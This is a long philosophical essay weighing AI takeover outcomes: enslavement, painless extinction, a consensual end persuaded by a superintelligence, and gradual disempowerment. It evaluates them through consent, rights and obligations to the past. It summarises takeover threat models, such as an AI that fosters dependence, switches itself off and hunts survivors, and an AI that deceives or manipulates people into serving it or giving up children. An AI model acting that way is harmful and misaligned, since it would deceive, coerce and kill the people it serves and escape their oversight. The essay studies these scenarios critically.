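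If the slaves survive, some compensation is possible, but in the abusive ending nobody is left to compensate. Suppose instead that the AI frees everyone after ten years and gives each of them a century of health and wealth, so that they all end up better off than if it had never come. The same people then suffer the harm and get the benefit, but most of us would still say that it wronged them. Nozick considered a rule that would let people violate others' rights as long as they paid full compensation. He rejected it as a general policy, partly because everybody would live in fear and partly because the victims might have demanded much more if they had been asked first.

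If the separateness of persons means we can't add up gains across people, because nobody enjoys the total, then perhaps we can't add up losses either, because nobody suffers the total. John Taurek argued in 1977, on similar grounds, that we have no duty to save the larger of two groups merely because it is larger. By the same reasoning, enslaving eight billion people would be no worse than enslaving one, which is very hard to believe.

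A more moderate view is that every extra victim makes an act worse, but benefits to other people can't simply cancel what is done to any of them. This treats harms and benefits differently, and a utilitarian will ask why. The best answer is probably that each slave has a complaint against being enslaved, while happy successors who never exist have no complaint. This won't satisfy someone who thinks the happiness they would have had matters anyway.

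### When enough is at stake

Few people think rights hold whatever the consequences. Nozick himself left open whether they could be violated to avoid a moral catastrophe. On threshold views, a right holds unless enough is at stake to override it.

Suppose an asteroid will kill everyone in ten years, and we can deflect it only if an AI system forces everyone to work on the problem until then. Many people would accept this, as they have accepted conscription in wartime. Now suppose the system instead forces us to do the same work to build computers for trillions of happy successors, after which humanity dies out. Far fewer would accept that, although the second project might do more good on the total view.

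In the asteroid case, the workers prevent a disaster and are among the people saved, whereas in the other case their work benefits somebody else. A threshold view must give weight to this difference if it is to protect anyone from longtermist arguments. Sagan's 500 trillion future people amount to 62,500 for each person enslaved, so their happiness, if counted in full, will pass almost any threshold. If only preventing harm counts, and never being born is not a harm, the slaves keep their right.

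Larry Alexander objects that thresholds are arbitrary. Suppose we may torture one person to save a thousand people but not to save 999. The danger to one more person then makes the torture permissible, although saving that person alone would never justify it. Michael Moore, who defends thresholds, compares this with a heap of sand. Heaps exist even though no particular grain turns a pile into one. This is a good reply, but a vague threshold gives people little protection from a powerful AI that estimates for itself whether the threshold has been met.

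### Killing compared with years of slavery

Suppose we had to choose between the painless killing and ten years of slavery, after which people are free and humanity carries on. On the total view, slavery is much better because future generations still get to live. For the people alive at the time, which is better depends on how bad the slavery is.

Someone with forty good years ahead loses all forty if she is killed painlessly. Suppose one year of slavery is as bad as losing *k* good years. Ten years of slavery followed by thirty good years is then as bad for her as losing 10*k* good years, so it is worse than death if *k* is more than 4. For a man with only twelve years left, ten years of slavery is worse than death if *k* is more than 1.2. In the report's earlier comparison of lost futures, *k* was 10, which would make slavery worse for both of them.

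A person can live through a period that is worse than nothing and still be better off than if she had died at the start of it. If *k* is 3, each year of slavery is worth minus two good years to the woman, so her ten years are worth minus twenty. The thirty good years that follow outweigh that loss.

Most people who lived in slavery tried to stay alive, which is weak evidence that their lives were still worth living. It is weak because many of them had children to protect or hoped to be free one day, and an efficient AI system might leave no such hope. Even when slavery is worse than death, that gives the slaves a reason to want to die, but it doesn't give anyone else permission to kill them. Someone who painlessly killed them all to spare them would be making one more decision for them.

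Suffering-focused views give special priority to reducing suffering. On the strictest of them, nothing else matters, so the painless killing is better than ten years of slavery, however well people live afterwards. It is also better than ordinary life, which always includes some suffering. R. N. Smart argued in 1958 that, on such a view, a ruler who could destroy the human race instantly and painlessly would have a duty to do so. Most people regard this as a good reason to reject the strict version.

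More moderate versions give suffering extra weight but let other things count too. They draw some support from the separateness of persons. Karl Popper denied that one person's pleasure could outweigh another person's pain. Jamie Mayerfeld argues that many of us would refuse to make one person suffer to give someone else a slightly greater amount of pleasure. That seems right, but it leaves open whether a vastly greater amount would be enough.

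#### Abuse that never ends

So far we have assumed that the slavery stops. In that case its total harm is fixed, and looks smaller when compared with a longer future. If the slavery never stops, a longer future also means more harm.

If *k* is 10, a year of slavery is worth minus nine good years. Five billion slaves at a time for ten million years would come to minus 4.5 × 10¹⁷ good years, which is nine times as bad as Sagan's future is good. Because this abuse doesn't lead to anything else, it is an outcome rather than part of a transition, so even people who judge only by outcomes have to give it full weight.

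The table ranks four cases with *k* at 10, for people with forty good years ahead.

| What counts | Least bad | Second | Third | Worst |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harm to people now alive | Painless killing | Slavery, then freedom | The abusive end | Slavery without end |
| Total wellbeing | Slavery, then freedom | Painless killing | The abusive end | Slavery without end |
| Suffering alone | Painless killing | The abusive end | Slavery, then freedom | Slavery without end |

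The last row ranks the abusive end above slavery followed by freedom because every generation born after the slaves are freed will also suffer a little. Few people would agree with that ranking, but all three rows put endless slavery last.

The slaves need not be human. Kaj Sotala and Lukas Gloor have suggested that a superintelligence with no concern for suffering might build worker robots or smaller AI programs that feel pain, if pain were an efficient way to control them. Pain seems to have evolved in animals because it was useful. So even if humanity died out in comfort, it could leave behind a world full of slaves.

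### Whether a superintelligence would want human slaves

Most slave owners have wanted slaves for their labor. The economist Evsey Domar argued in 1970 that slavery and serfdom are most attractive to landowners where land is plentiful and workers are scarce, since free workers can leave and farm for themselves. Advanced AI would make labor plentiful. Once a robot can do a job for less than it costs to feed and guard a person, enslaving people to do that job is unprofitable. The danger of enslavement is greater before then, while an AI system still needs people to do physical work.

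Even then, it might not need force. In *We're the best servants anyone could dream of!*, an extract from his book on AI, Stock (2026) points out that people already work day and night to build chips, power stations and data centres. He says an AI that wanted servants could let us believe that the work was our own idea. But an engineer who works late at a data centre is not a slave, because she is paid and can resign. She would be closer to one if an AI had deceived her to get her labour, since it would be using her without giving her a real choice.

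Stock doesn't expect AI to destroy humanity, but he describes how it could. It would wait a century, until people depended on it for everything, and then switch itself off. He thinks 95% of the population would die within months. The system could then restart and hunt down the survivors. He says this would all happen "without physical violence", but hunting people down is violent. Even without the hunt, billions of people would starve or freeze to death in terror, so this end would not be peaceful.

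An AI might also have little to gain by killing us. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* guesses that killing us would give it only a billionth to a trillionth more resources, and that keeping the Earth livable would probably delay it by about a month. The commenter still thinks there is roughly a 50% chance that an AI takeover would involve billions of deaths, partly because rapid industrial growth could wreck our habitat. If these guesses are about right, we have more reason to fear neglect than slavery, and an AI that cared about us even slightly might spare us.

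Van Belle (2026), in *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, offers another reason for hope. A superintelligence might treat us well because it hopes its own, more powerful successors will treat it well. He is highly confident in this principle. He is equally confident that a superintelligence would put its own needs before ours, and that superior minds might differ morally much more than people do, with the worst of them more malicious than we can imagine. He admits there is no empirical evidence for any of this.

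These arguments are less reassuring when people control the AI. Some people enjoy cruelty or want revenge, and cheap robots wouldn't change that. Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, leans towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad than a person using AI to seize power. Someone who would seize the world is more likely than most people to be ruthless and self-obsessed, and he thinks an AI is less likely to be sadistic. He allows that a ruler with secure power and plenty of everything would have fewer practical reasons to mistreat anyone. He also warns that AI systems trained mainly on automated tasks may learn to be productive without learning to be kind, so his comparison could be too generous to them.

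### What the manner of a takeover tells us about the future

Even people who care only about the outcome have reason to ask how an AI took power. An AI that enslaves us is evidently willing to let weaker minds suffer, and it may go on to create a great many of them.

Years of needless cruelty would be much stronger evidence that an AI had bad values than a takeover alone would be. Davidson thinks that whether an AI takes over depends mainly on how willing it is to cooperate and respect the law, because power is useful for almost any long-term goal. A takeover would therefore be strong evidence that the AI was uncooperative but only moderate evidence that its values were bad. A well-meaning AI might conceivably seize power to prevent a disaster, but it is hard to see why it would keep people enslaved.

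Made-up numbers can illustrate how enslavement could be stronger evidence of an AI's bad aims than a violent takeover. Suppose we start out thinking an AI is equally likely to have good or bad aims. If 30% of AIs with good aims and 60% of those with bad aims would seize power by force, then a violent takeover lowers the probability that the AI's aims are good from 50% to about 33%. If 0.1% of AIs with good aims and 10% of those with bad aims would enslave people, then enslavement lowers that probability from 50% to about 1%.

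Slavery is a much stronger sign of a bad transition than peacefulness is of a good one. Barnett (2020), in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, a thread he has since added to, expects that AIs with aims unlike ours will mostly seek legal rights, find jobs and trade with us, and will not overthrow governments. Elsewhere, he says a violent takeover would be bad, but one in which people willingly transfer power through legal and economic processes would probably be good, or at least neutral.

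An AI that could get what it wanted lawfully would have little reason to risk a coup, whether its aims were good or bad. If 95% of AIs with good aims and 90% of those with bad aims would take over peacefully, then a peaceful takeover raises the chance of good aims from 50% to only about 51%. So even if Barnett is right that the takeover will be peaceful, we would still know very little about what comes next.

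Barnett is also optimistic because he thinks these AIs will probably be conscious and, since they learn from human data, will share many of our moral concepts. But these reasons don't depend on how the AIs come to power. Lawful conduct can also be deadly. One critic asked him about AIs that buy up farmland until people can't feed themselves. He agreed that it would be bad if many people died as a result, but he expects automation to create so much wealth that providing for everyone will be easy.

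The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has asked which AIs we should be willing to hand the universe to, even if they don't share our aims. He calls an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control than accept a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of an AI that tries to do what we want. He once guessed that successors with different aims might recover about 25% of the value we would otherwise lose by building them, though he thought further reflection could move that figure to zero or above 90%. He focused mostly on what they would do with other stars and galaxies, and set aside what would happen to us on Earth. But if abuse is strong evidence of bad values, how they treat us on Earth should affect how much we expect from them elsewhere.

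Christiano warns against judging AIs by how likeable they are. He says comparing them to a company like PepsiCo would be just as accurate as thinking of them as our children, which people tend to do. Developers could train an AI to seem more human than we do, and we might then hand it the universe out of sympathy, even though an AI can deserve kind treatment without being fit to rule.

He also imagines a better test, which he admits is completely impractical. We would simulate an entire alien civilization, put it in our position, and see whether it would hand its own world to simulated strangers rather than risk extinction. We would give it control only if it did so. The test would fail if the aliens could seem generous and then betray us.

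The same problem arises with any AI that still needs our cooperation, since it has a reason to treat us well whatever its values are. Kind treatment is better evidence of good values when the AI could gain from cruelty at little risk to itself. But we might not see how an AI behaves in that position until it has taken control, and by then we could no longer refuse it.

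## What a consensual end would require

Consent usually counts only when four conditions are met, one of which is the power to refuse. The Nuremberg Code, which American judges issued in 1947 after trying Nazi doctors for experiments on prisoners, contains all four. The person has to understand what will happen, be competent to decide, choose without force or deceit, and be free to stop once the experiment has begun. Much more is at stake in the end of humanity than in an experiment, so the conditions for consenting to it should be at least as strict.

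To consent, people would need to know who would look after them in old age and what would come after them. Someone who has no children because she believes that conscious machines will carry on our culture has not agreed to a future of unconscious ones. Patients can consent to risky operations because surgeons know how earlier patients fared, but nobody knows how a species' last generation usually fares.

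Most adults are competent to decide whether to have children, but about two billion people now alive are under fifteen. Adults can also be under pressure. A couple who want a child but can't afford a bigger flat have not freely chosen to be childless. Similarly, a government does not freely cede control to machines if it does so only because its rivals do.

People could withdraw their consent only for a limited time. If births stopped tomorrow, the last people who could easily restart them would be today's newborn girls, whose fertile years would end in about 45 years. Thirty years from now, nearly all the women who could still have children would be between 30 and 45, and they would all have been children when births stopped. Frozen embryos and artificial wombs might extend the deadline. Even so, a consensual end would need the continuing agreement of people who were too young to agree at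 the start.

### Private choices and a collective decision

A "consensual" end could mean that humanity decides together to end, or that billions of people privately choose not to have children and humanity dies out as a result. A woman who chooses not to have children has consented to her own childlessness, but not necessarily to extinction, since she may be counting on other people to have children. Similarly, people who buy their books online haven't agreed to close the local bookshop, even if it closes because of them.

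Suppose the last 100 people live on an island, and 99 of them want humanity to end with them. The other, Ana, wants descendants. If having children is a private matter, she can have a child with any willing partner or donor without the others' approval. If the islanders decide collectively to die out, they must persuade Ana or stop her. Unlike private choices about having children, the collective decision therefore needs unanimity or force.

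Private choice still doesn't give Ana what she wants. Her child would have nobody to start a family with, so she would probably never have grandchildren. A larger minority could also die out if it were too small, however many children it wanted. Torres cites estimates that a population needs between 150 and 40,000 people to have enough genetic diversity to last.

The other islanders probably don't wrong Ana by having no children. Robert Nozick imagined 26 men and 26 women who all want to marry and who agree about which partners are most desirable. Once everyone else has paired off, the last two can only marry each other or stay single. Nozick thought their choice was still voluntary, because the others had acted within their rights. Ana's neighbours are within their rights too, since she has no claim on them to produce partners for her children.

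Leaving the choice to individuals avoids overriding a minority, but it would end humanity only if almost everybody chose the same way. In a population of eight billion, even one person in 100 would easily be enough to keep humanity going. Suppose each of six billion adults independently had a one in ten million chance of wanting descendants. On average, about 600 people would want them, and the probability that nobody would is e⁻⁶⁰⁰, or less than 1 in 10²⁶⁰. Real choices are not independent, because people influence each other. So if everybody did choose to have no descendants, their choices would almost certainly have a common cause, and whether the end was consensual would depend on that cause.

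### What a majority may do

Majority voting is usually a fair way to settle disagreements, partly because the people who lose one vote may win the next. After a vote for extinction, they may not get another chance. Ana also has more at stake than the other 99. If she has a child, they can still live and die without children, but if they stop her, she loses something she may want more than anything else.

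The majority can still make decisions that are bad for Ana. It doesn't have to pay for fertility treatment or build a school for one pupil. If the island's only midwife retires and nobody wants to train as a replacement, that is bad luck for Ana. But if the others send the midwife away to make her give up, they are imposing the end on someone who refuses it.

The majority's best argument for stopping Ana is that, if the islanders are all around forty, her child may spend its last decades alone. That would be a terrible thing to do to someone, and Ana ought to take it very seriously. The argument sounds strange coming from the majority, though, because they could prevent the child's loneliness by having a few children themselves. Nobody could demand this of them, but they can hardly blame the loneliness entirely on Ana.

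Existing children raise a different problem. Parents can consent to an operation on a child only if it is in the child's interest. In 1986, the Supreme Court of Canada refused to let a mother have her mentally disabled adult daughter sterilised, and ruled that courts should never authorise sterilisation on another person's behalf for non-medical reasons. The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that children have a right to an open future, so adults must not close off choices that children will be entitled to make when they grow up. Sterilising every child would violate this right. If adults only stop having babies themselves, existing children can still decide later whether to have their own, though the population will be shrinking by then.

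A vote on extinction could include everyone only after about eighteen years without births, because until then some people would be too young to vote. If people freely stopped having children for that long, the youngest women would still have about 27 years to change their minds. A vote at that point would be much fairer than a vote today, but it would still not justify stopping anyone who voted against extinction from having a child.

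### Persuasion by a superintelligence

A superintelligence could cause everyone to agree to humanity's end. Torres does not object to such an end if the machine uses good arguments and no coercion. But in Torres's scenario, the machine converts everyone to Benatar's view of birth through what Bostrom calls a superpower of "social manipulation". A machine with that power might be able to convince people even with bad arguments.

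*Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)* (Metzinger 2017) describes a machine with better motives. It respects our interests and the values we gave it, and we accept it as an authority on ethics. By studying our minds, it learns that conscious creatures suffer far more than they realise, and that almost none of them have lives that are good on balance. It also infers that we care more about reducing suffering than about increasing happiness, because we think it more urgent to help someone who is suffering than to make a contented person happier. Since nobody can suffer from not existing, it concludes that it would be best if there were no more conscious beings on Earth.

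Metzinger's machine expects us to resist this conclusion because of our "existence bias", an evolved tendency to do almost anything to go on existing. He stresses that the scenario is a tool for thinking, not a prediction, and asks how we would argue against the machine if it gently showed us its findings.

Metzinger says that the scenario doesn't assume any objective moral facts, and that the machine only tries to make our own moral intuitions consistent. But there is usually more than one way to do that. We also want humanity to continue, and we might keep that wish and give suffering less weight than the machine does. If the machine is trying to work out what we value, and we still reject its conclusion after careful thought, our rejection is evidence that it has made a mistake. It can't dismiss all such evidence as bias without assuming that its conclusion is correct.

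The idea of an existence bias also makes it harder to see how the end could be consensual. Metzinger's machine concludes that humans cannot act in their own enlightened best interest. If we are too biased to refuse competently, it is unclear why our agreement should count for more. The machine could alter our brains to remove the bias and then ask again, but that would be like giving a patient a drug to make her agreeable before asking for her consent.

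Informed consent also requires people to know the alternatives. Metzinger himself describes one, in which the machine helps us change our brains so that our lives become good on balance. He points out that wild animals would go on suffering, so this alternative might not satisfy a machine that cared about all conscious creatures. But it would satisfy many people, and an adviser who recommended extinction without mentioning it would be withholding something important.

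Metzinger thinks that most people could never accept the machine's conclusion, however good its arguments were, and that humanity would immediately declare war on it. If he is right, the machine could end humanity only by manipulation or force. Gloor's *A reply to Thomas Metzinger’s BAAN thought experiment* describes the machine's purpose as helping us with ethical deliberation. People who ask for that kind of help haven't agreed to follow the advice they get.

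#### When the persuader is far cleverer

A speaker can be cleverer than the audience without manipulating it, as good teachers show. The philosopher Robert Noggle holds, roughly, that manipulators try to give other people beliefs, desires or emotions that the manipulators themselves consider faulty. Warning people of a danger is therefore manipulative if you exaggerate it to frighten them, but not if you sincerely believe it is as great as you say. By this test, a machine that was convinced by Benatar's argument and explained it honestly would be persuading us. If it withheld a strong objection because we would never think of it ourselves, it would be manipulating us, even if everything it said was true.

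However, we would have to apply the test from the outside. When people of similar ability argue, we can usually assume that it is easier to argue well for something true. This assumption may fail when the speaker is much cleverer than the listener. The better a speaker is at persuading people of anything, true or false, the less we learn from being persuaded. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that birth is always a harm. If an ordinary philosopher would convince you 60% of the time when the claim is true and 20% of the time when it is false, being convinced should raise your estimate to 75%. If a superintelligence would convince you 99% of the time when the claim is true and 98% of the time when it is false, being convinced should raise your estimate to only about 50.3%.

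English law deals with a milder version of this problem when a client makes a large gift to her solicitor. The courts presume undue influence, and the solicitor has to show that the client made the gift freely, usually by showing that she had independent advice. A superintelligence that persuaded us to die out would be in a similar position, because it would then have the Earth to itself. Metzinger's machine might want nothing for itself, which would remove the conflict of interest, but we would still need some way of knowing that it didn't.

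People might get independent advice from another AI system that argued for the opposite conclusion, provided that the two systems were not secretly cooperating. They could also write out the arguments in their own words and see whether they still found them convincing a year later. We often trust doctors whose reasoning we can't follow, because their earlier patients recovered, and a machine could similarly earn some trust by first giving moral advice on smaller, reversible matters. None of this would prove that its argument for extinction was sound. But people who stop having children have several decades to keep checking the argument, and they would have good reason to refuse if the machine tried to hurry them.

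If the persuasion was manipulative, the agreed end is much more like the case where somebody secretly makes everyone infertile. In both cases, people who would have wanted children never have them because somebody else interfered, even if they die content.

### Mill on selling oneself into slavery

Consent doesn't make everything permissible. If two people agree to a duel and one of them dies, the law treats the survivor as a killer. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill says society should generally leave adults alone in matters that concern only themselves, or that involve other people only with their "free, voluntary, and undeceived consent". Yet he thinks a contract in which a man sells himself into slavery should be void.

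Mill argues that we let people decide how to live because we respect their freedom. A man who sells himself into slavery uses his freedom to give it up for good, which defeats the purpose of letting him decide. Mill concludes that the principle of freedom can't require that someone be free not to be free. Nozick disagrees and thinks a free system would allow people to sell themselves.

Mill's argument against voluntary slavery doesn't rule out extinction by consent, even though extinction also ends every later use of human freedom. His argument depends on the slave living on under an owner who can ignore him, even if at forty he bitterly regrets what he signed at twenty. If people choose not to have children, they remain free for the rest of their lives, and nobody is left afterwards whose wishes could be ignored. Mill's objection also can't be simply that the decision is permanent, since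 having a child is permanent too.

The argument does apply to a binding pact. Suppose everyone agrees at twenty never to have children, and asks machines to enforce the agreement. A woman who changes her mind at thirty-five is in much the same position as the slave, at least in this part of her life. A consensual end can therefore consist of choices that people keep making, but not of a single choice that machines enforce.

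The same reasoning applies even more clearly to a vote to give an AI system permanent control over everything. The voters would give up their own freedom and that of children who had no vote. If the system later enslaved people, even a fair and unanimous vote wouldn't mean that humanity had consented to being enslaved. The voters would have agreed to a ruler they expected to be kind, and they would have had no way to withdraw once it was cruel.

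### Jonas on humanity's right to end itself

Mill's argument is about the freedom of the people choosing, but Hans Jonas thinks it would be wrong for humanity to choose to end itself even if everyone stayed free. In *Technology and Responsibility*, Jonas (1973) proposes that we should act only in ways that are compatible with "the permanence of genuine human life". He admits this doesn't follow from Kant's test, which asks whether everyone could act on a principle without contradiction. There is no contradiction in the thought that humanity will end one day, or that people now alive might be happy in a way that leaves nobody to come after them. Jonas still thinks humanity ought to continue, even if unhappiness always outweighs happiness.

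Jonas addresses the principle to public policy, not private conduct, so a couple who have no children don't violate it, but a world parliament that voted for extinction would. It is less clear what should happen if billions of couples made the same choice. Governments would presumably have a duty to respond, perhaps by making it easier to raise children. But the principle sets no obvious limit on how much pressure they could apply, so anyone who accepts it needs another principle to rule out forcing people to have children.

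In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, Jonas says that an individual's right to suicide is open to argument and that we must grant it in at least some circumstances, but that humanity as a whole never has such a right. *The Dialectical Dynamic of Life's Self-Preservation in Hans Jonas' Philosophical Biology* (Franzini Tibaldeo and Frogneux, 2020) quotes passages that help explain the difference. For Jonas, our basic responsibility is to the "idea of Man", not to particular people, and this idea requires that there be human beings to embody it. I can cancel a debt you owe me, but not one you owe someone else. Likewise, if the duty to keep humanity going isn't owed to the people now alive, they can't cancel it, even unanimously.

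Claremont Review of Books' *technology philosophy and faith* quotes Jonas's rule that we must never gamble with the "existence or essence of man as a whole". He wants humanity to survive and people to keep the capacity to be truly human, which includes taking responsibility for what they do. A population of cheerful slaves who had lost this capacity would fail his test, as would an empty planet. But if the slaves were miserable and still had the capacity, Jonas would seem to prefer their continued existence to the agreed end. Few people who care about consent will want to accept this conclusion.

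His principle is also only as good as its foundation. A doctoral thesis on Jonas, *On the Outcry of Mute Things*, reconstructs it roughly like this:

1. The capacity to have purposes is good in itself.
2. Whatever is good in itself ought to exist.
3. If something that ought to exist comes under our power, we have a duty to preserve it.
4. Humans have this capacity, and technology has put humanity's existence under our power.
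5. So we have a duty to make sure that humanity continues.

Jonas treats the first claim as an axiom, but he thinks that anyone who denies it faces a paradox, because people who want to be free of all purposes have made that their purpose. This isn't much of a paradox, since someone can coherently work hard in order to retire, even though success will end her work. A last generation could similarly have the purpose of bringing human purposes to a good end.

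The thesis raises a different objection, that the argument proves too much. Jonas believes that all living things have purposes, since even the simplest organism acts to keep itself alive. Every living thing in our power would then have a claim on us, and we would need a further reason to put humans first. Jonas hints at one reply, that only humans can recognise what is good and take responsibility for it, but an AI system might be able to do the same. He distinguishes between a clock, whose purpose belongs to its maker, and a court, whose judges share its purpose and act on it. He would probably have classed an AI system with the clock, but that would be harder to justify for a system that sincerely tried to work out what it ought to do.

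### Obligations to people who have died

A simpler reason why the agreement of everyone alive isn't enough may be that we also owe something to the dead. Kaczmarek and Beard defend this idea in *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past* (2020), using a case about a liver transplant.

Jeff will die without a new liver. A stranger, Michael, has no duty to help but gives him part of his own liver, which shortens Michael's life by ten years. Jeff then drinks heavily and dies of cirrhosis four months later. Most of us feel that Jeff was not just foolish but also wronged Michael. Kaczmarek and Beard conclude that when someone makes a great sacrifice to make a greater good possible for us, we wrong them if we fail to promote that good. If past generations made sacrifices so that humanity could flourish for a long time, letting it end early would mean treating them as Jeff treated Michael.

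Finneron-Burns replies in *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness*. She thinks we can betray someone's trust only if we had a prior agreement with them, and we never made one with the dead. If I give my neighbours a million dollars hoping they will save it for their children's education, and they spend it on a new kitchen, she thinks they haven't betrayed my trust.

In *Do We Owe the Past a Future?*, Kaczmarek and Beard answer that the neighbours do betray it, but may be justified because giving up the kitchen would be a sacrifice of their own, and might be too much to ask. On their view, a sacrifice gives the people who benefit a reason to make the most of it, and whether this reason becomes an obligation depends partly on how much they would have to give up. Kaczmarek and Beard also accept that a sacrifice can't oblige anyone to make a greater one in return.

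This limit weakens their case against the agreed end. Pregnancy, birth and twenty years of raising a child are a lot to ask of someone who doesn't want children. Many of our ancestors gave up less than that for distant generations, since most of them were mainly trying to look after their own families. If the burden excuses each person from having a child, then nobody may be obliged to keep humanity going, even though the dead have some claim that it should continue. That claim is stronger against people who would cause extinction when they could easily avoid it, such as a government that released a dangerous AI system to win a contract.

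Finneron-Burns also objects that Kaczmarek and Beard assume people can benefit from coming into existence. They reply that most people already accept something like this. We are grateful to Stanislav Petrov and Vasili Arkhipov, who helped prevent a nuclear war during the Cold War. Many of us would never have been born if the war had happened, so we can't say that Petrov and Arkhipov made us better off than we would otherwise have been. If we still have reason to thank them, they must have done something good for us in some other sense.

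Their argument also doesn't require a duty to create happy people for those people's own sake. The complaint belongs to the people who made the sacrifices, and it grows if their sacrifices achieve less than they could have. This cleverly gives the lost future some moral weight without attributing complaints to people who never exist. But the weight depends on what past people were trying to achieve. A soldier who died to save his village may have achieved what he died for. The philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer, who thought it would have been better if the Earth had stayed as lifeless as the moon, would not have minded if humanity ended.

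Some people in the past, such as those who gave their lives to end slavery, would have much more reason to complain about an abusive end than an agreed one. If humanity freely died out after a long period without slavery, it would at least have preserved what they achieved until the last person died, whereas carelessly building a machine that enslaved everyone would undo it.

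## A peaceful end that nobody chose

People could also lose control of their future without a vote, a pact or a machine that set out to enslave anyone. In the unchosen decline, control passes to AI systems through many small decisions, most of which look sensible at the time, and humanity dwindles without violence. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how such a loss of control could happen.

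### How institutions could stop needing people

Kulveit and colleagues start from the reasons institutions have for treating people well. Voters can dismiss a government, and shoppers can boycott a company. But they think it may matter even more that economies, states and cultures need human labour and thought to function. In the US, pay for labour is about 60% of GDP and consumer spending is about 70%. People have money to spend mainly because somebody needs their work.

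AI could remove this need in several steps:

1. AI systems become better and cheaper than people at most work, so companies use them instead. People earn less, and companies have less reason to make what people want.
2. Governments come to rely on taxes from AI profits and no longer on taxes from workers. They then have less reason to educate their citizens or listen to them, much like governments that live on oil revenue.
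3. AI replaces soldiers and police. Even a dictator now needs people to carry out orders, and those people can refuse.
4. AI systems create and spread more of our culture. A harmful ideology used to die out if it ruined the communities that held it, but an ideology that machines spread doesn't need healthy human followers.
5. Each of these losses makes the others harder to repair. If the state supports people who have lost their jobs, they depend on the state for money just when the state has stopped depending on them.

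None of this requires an AI to want power. Every system could do exactly what its owner asked.

Nobody has seen how a state behaves when it needs none of its citizens. Two cases suggest that need may not be the main reason institutions treat people well. Many countries look after pensioners who will never work again, and Norway has stayed democratic despite its oil wealth. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil, and the states that look after pensioners still need nearly everyone else.

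*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they assume AI will progress without interruption. A crisis partway through might lead people to take back control while they still could.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but have less and less influence. They compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than before but whose cultures are marginal in the states around them. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to get what they need to live. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the loss of influence would be effectively irreversible and could plausibly lead to human extinction.

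This route to extinction would involve suffering, because people who can't afford food suffer even if nobody attacks them. The unchosen decline would be gentle only if people stayed comfortable while their numbers fell. For example, if AI companions replaced so many human partners that each generation was half the size of the last, eight billion people would dwindle to nobody in about 33 generations, or roughly a thousand years.

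### What is wrong with it if nobody suffers

An end that people agreed to could take just as long as one that nobody chose, with the same births, deaths and comforts. Both would then involve the same amount of suffering and the same number of early deaths and lost future lives.

If people in the agreed end changed their minds and wanted humanity to continue, they could have more children. In the unchosen decline, they might vote for cheaper family homes or limits on AI companions, but nothing would change because the government would no longer have to do what voters wanted.

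*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) summarises three ways the philosopher Adam Bales thinks AI could disempower people. AI systems could dominate people by exercising power over them, incapacitate them by making it harder for them to get what they want, or disenfranchise them by becoming the ones who determine humanity's future. A comfortable decline need only involve disenfranchisement.

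Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set achievable goals and reliably achieve them. They add that people can have control at one level and lack it at another. Someone in the unchosen decline might decide what to eat, where to travel and whom to marry, but have no say in whether her town or her species survives.

If having a say matters, particular people are wronged when they lose it, so a contractualist can count the loss as a personal objection. People born late in the decline could object too, even though they would never have had a say and might not miss it. People born into slavery have never been free either, and nobody thinks this removes their complaint.

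It is harder to identify who wronged them. A manager who lets software choose suppliers can truthfully say that his decision made almost no difference to anyone's control over the future, even if ten million such decisions together remove all of it. Drivers can say the same about air pollution, and we usually respond by asking governments to set rules. The clearest wrongdoers in the unchosen decline may therefore be governments that saw it happening and could have stopped it but did nothing.

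### Whether government is only a service

Some people would not object to losing control of government if AI governed well. The blogger Scott Alexander uses "true successionism" for the view that AIs should take over even if they kill people or override human interests. He contrasts it with "handoverism", the view that people should put their own interests first, but may serve those interests best by giving power to AIs that share their aims. Alexander rejects true successionism and finds handoverism plausible. Not every successionist is a true successionist in his sense. Shiller, for example, wants artificial successors but rules out force.

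Alexander thinks a liberal should see the state as a provider of services, such as public order and help for the poor. We would let robots collect the rubbish if they did it better than people, so he asks why we shouldn't let them make laws on the same condition.

His mildest proposal is to make AI soldiers loyal to democracy itself rather than to any person, which addresses the danger that Kulveit and colleagues see in automated armies. A bolder proposal would let an AI run for president. Another would give every citizen an AI representative that votes as the citizen would if they had more time and information. The citizen could overrule it.

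*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) also treats government largely as a means to good decisions. It points out that voters already hand power to elected representatives, and that few people object to denying children the vote. On this view, democratic participation may be valuable only for what it leads to.

Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, disagrees. NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* quotes him as writing that we should never sacrifice "legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security". He thinks the argument against autocracy applies word for word to government by AI. Kwame Nkrumah, who led Ghana to independence, similarly said he preferred self-government with danger to servitude in tranquillity.

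We also let patients refuse treatment even when their doctors know better. Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, makes the same point about citizens. He keeps his standing as a citizen even if his neighbour has better judgment, and he sees no reason why he should lose it because a machine is cleverer.

A defender of the service view can answer that a patient decides about her own body, whereas a single voter among 100 million decides almost nothing. But the voter would still lose her place in a group that can remove its rulers. For the same reason, the comparisons with representatives and children don't settle the matter. Representatives have to win the next election, and children grow up, but people under a superintelligence might remain in the position of children for good.

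Another of Ball's arguments is less convincing. The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI* describes a lecture in which he said that humans should stay in charge because we made our history and built civilization. The reviewer agrees with the conclusion but finds the defence inadequate because Ball gives no role to virtue or value. Ball's argument would also imply that a family that founded a city centuries ago has a right to go on running it. The family may be proud of the city, but founding it gives them no such right.

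Even if self-government matters in its own right, it need not matter more than everything else. If AI government would prevent a million deaths a year, many reasonable people would want it, so Amodei's "never" is probably too strong. He doubts that autocracies decide better, but someone who values self-government still has to say what to do if AIs would decide better than people. People have sometimes accepted less democracy in an emergency. Britain held no general election between 1935 and 1945, and most people put up with this because they expected elections to resume after the war.

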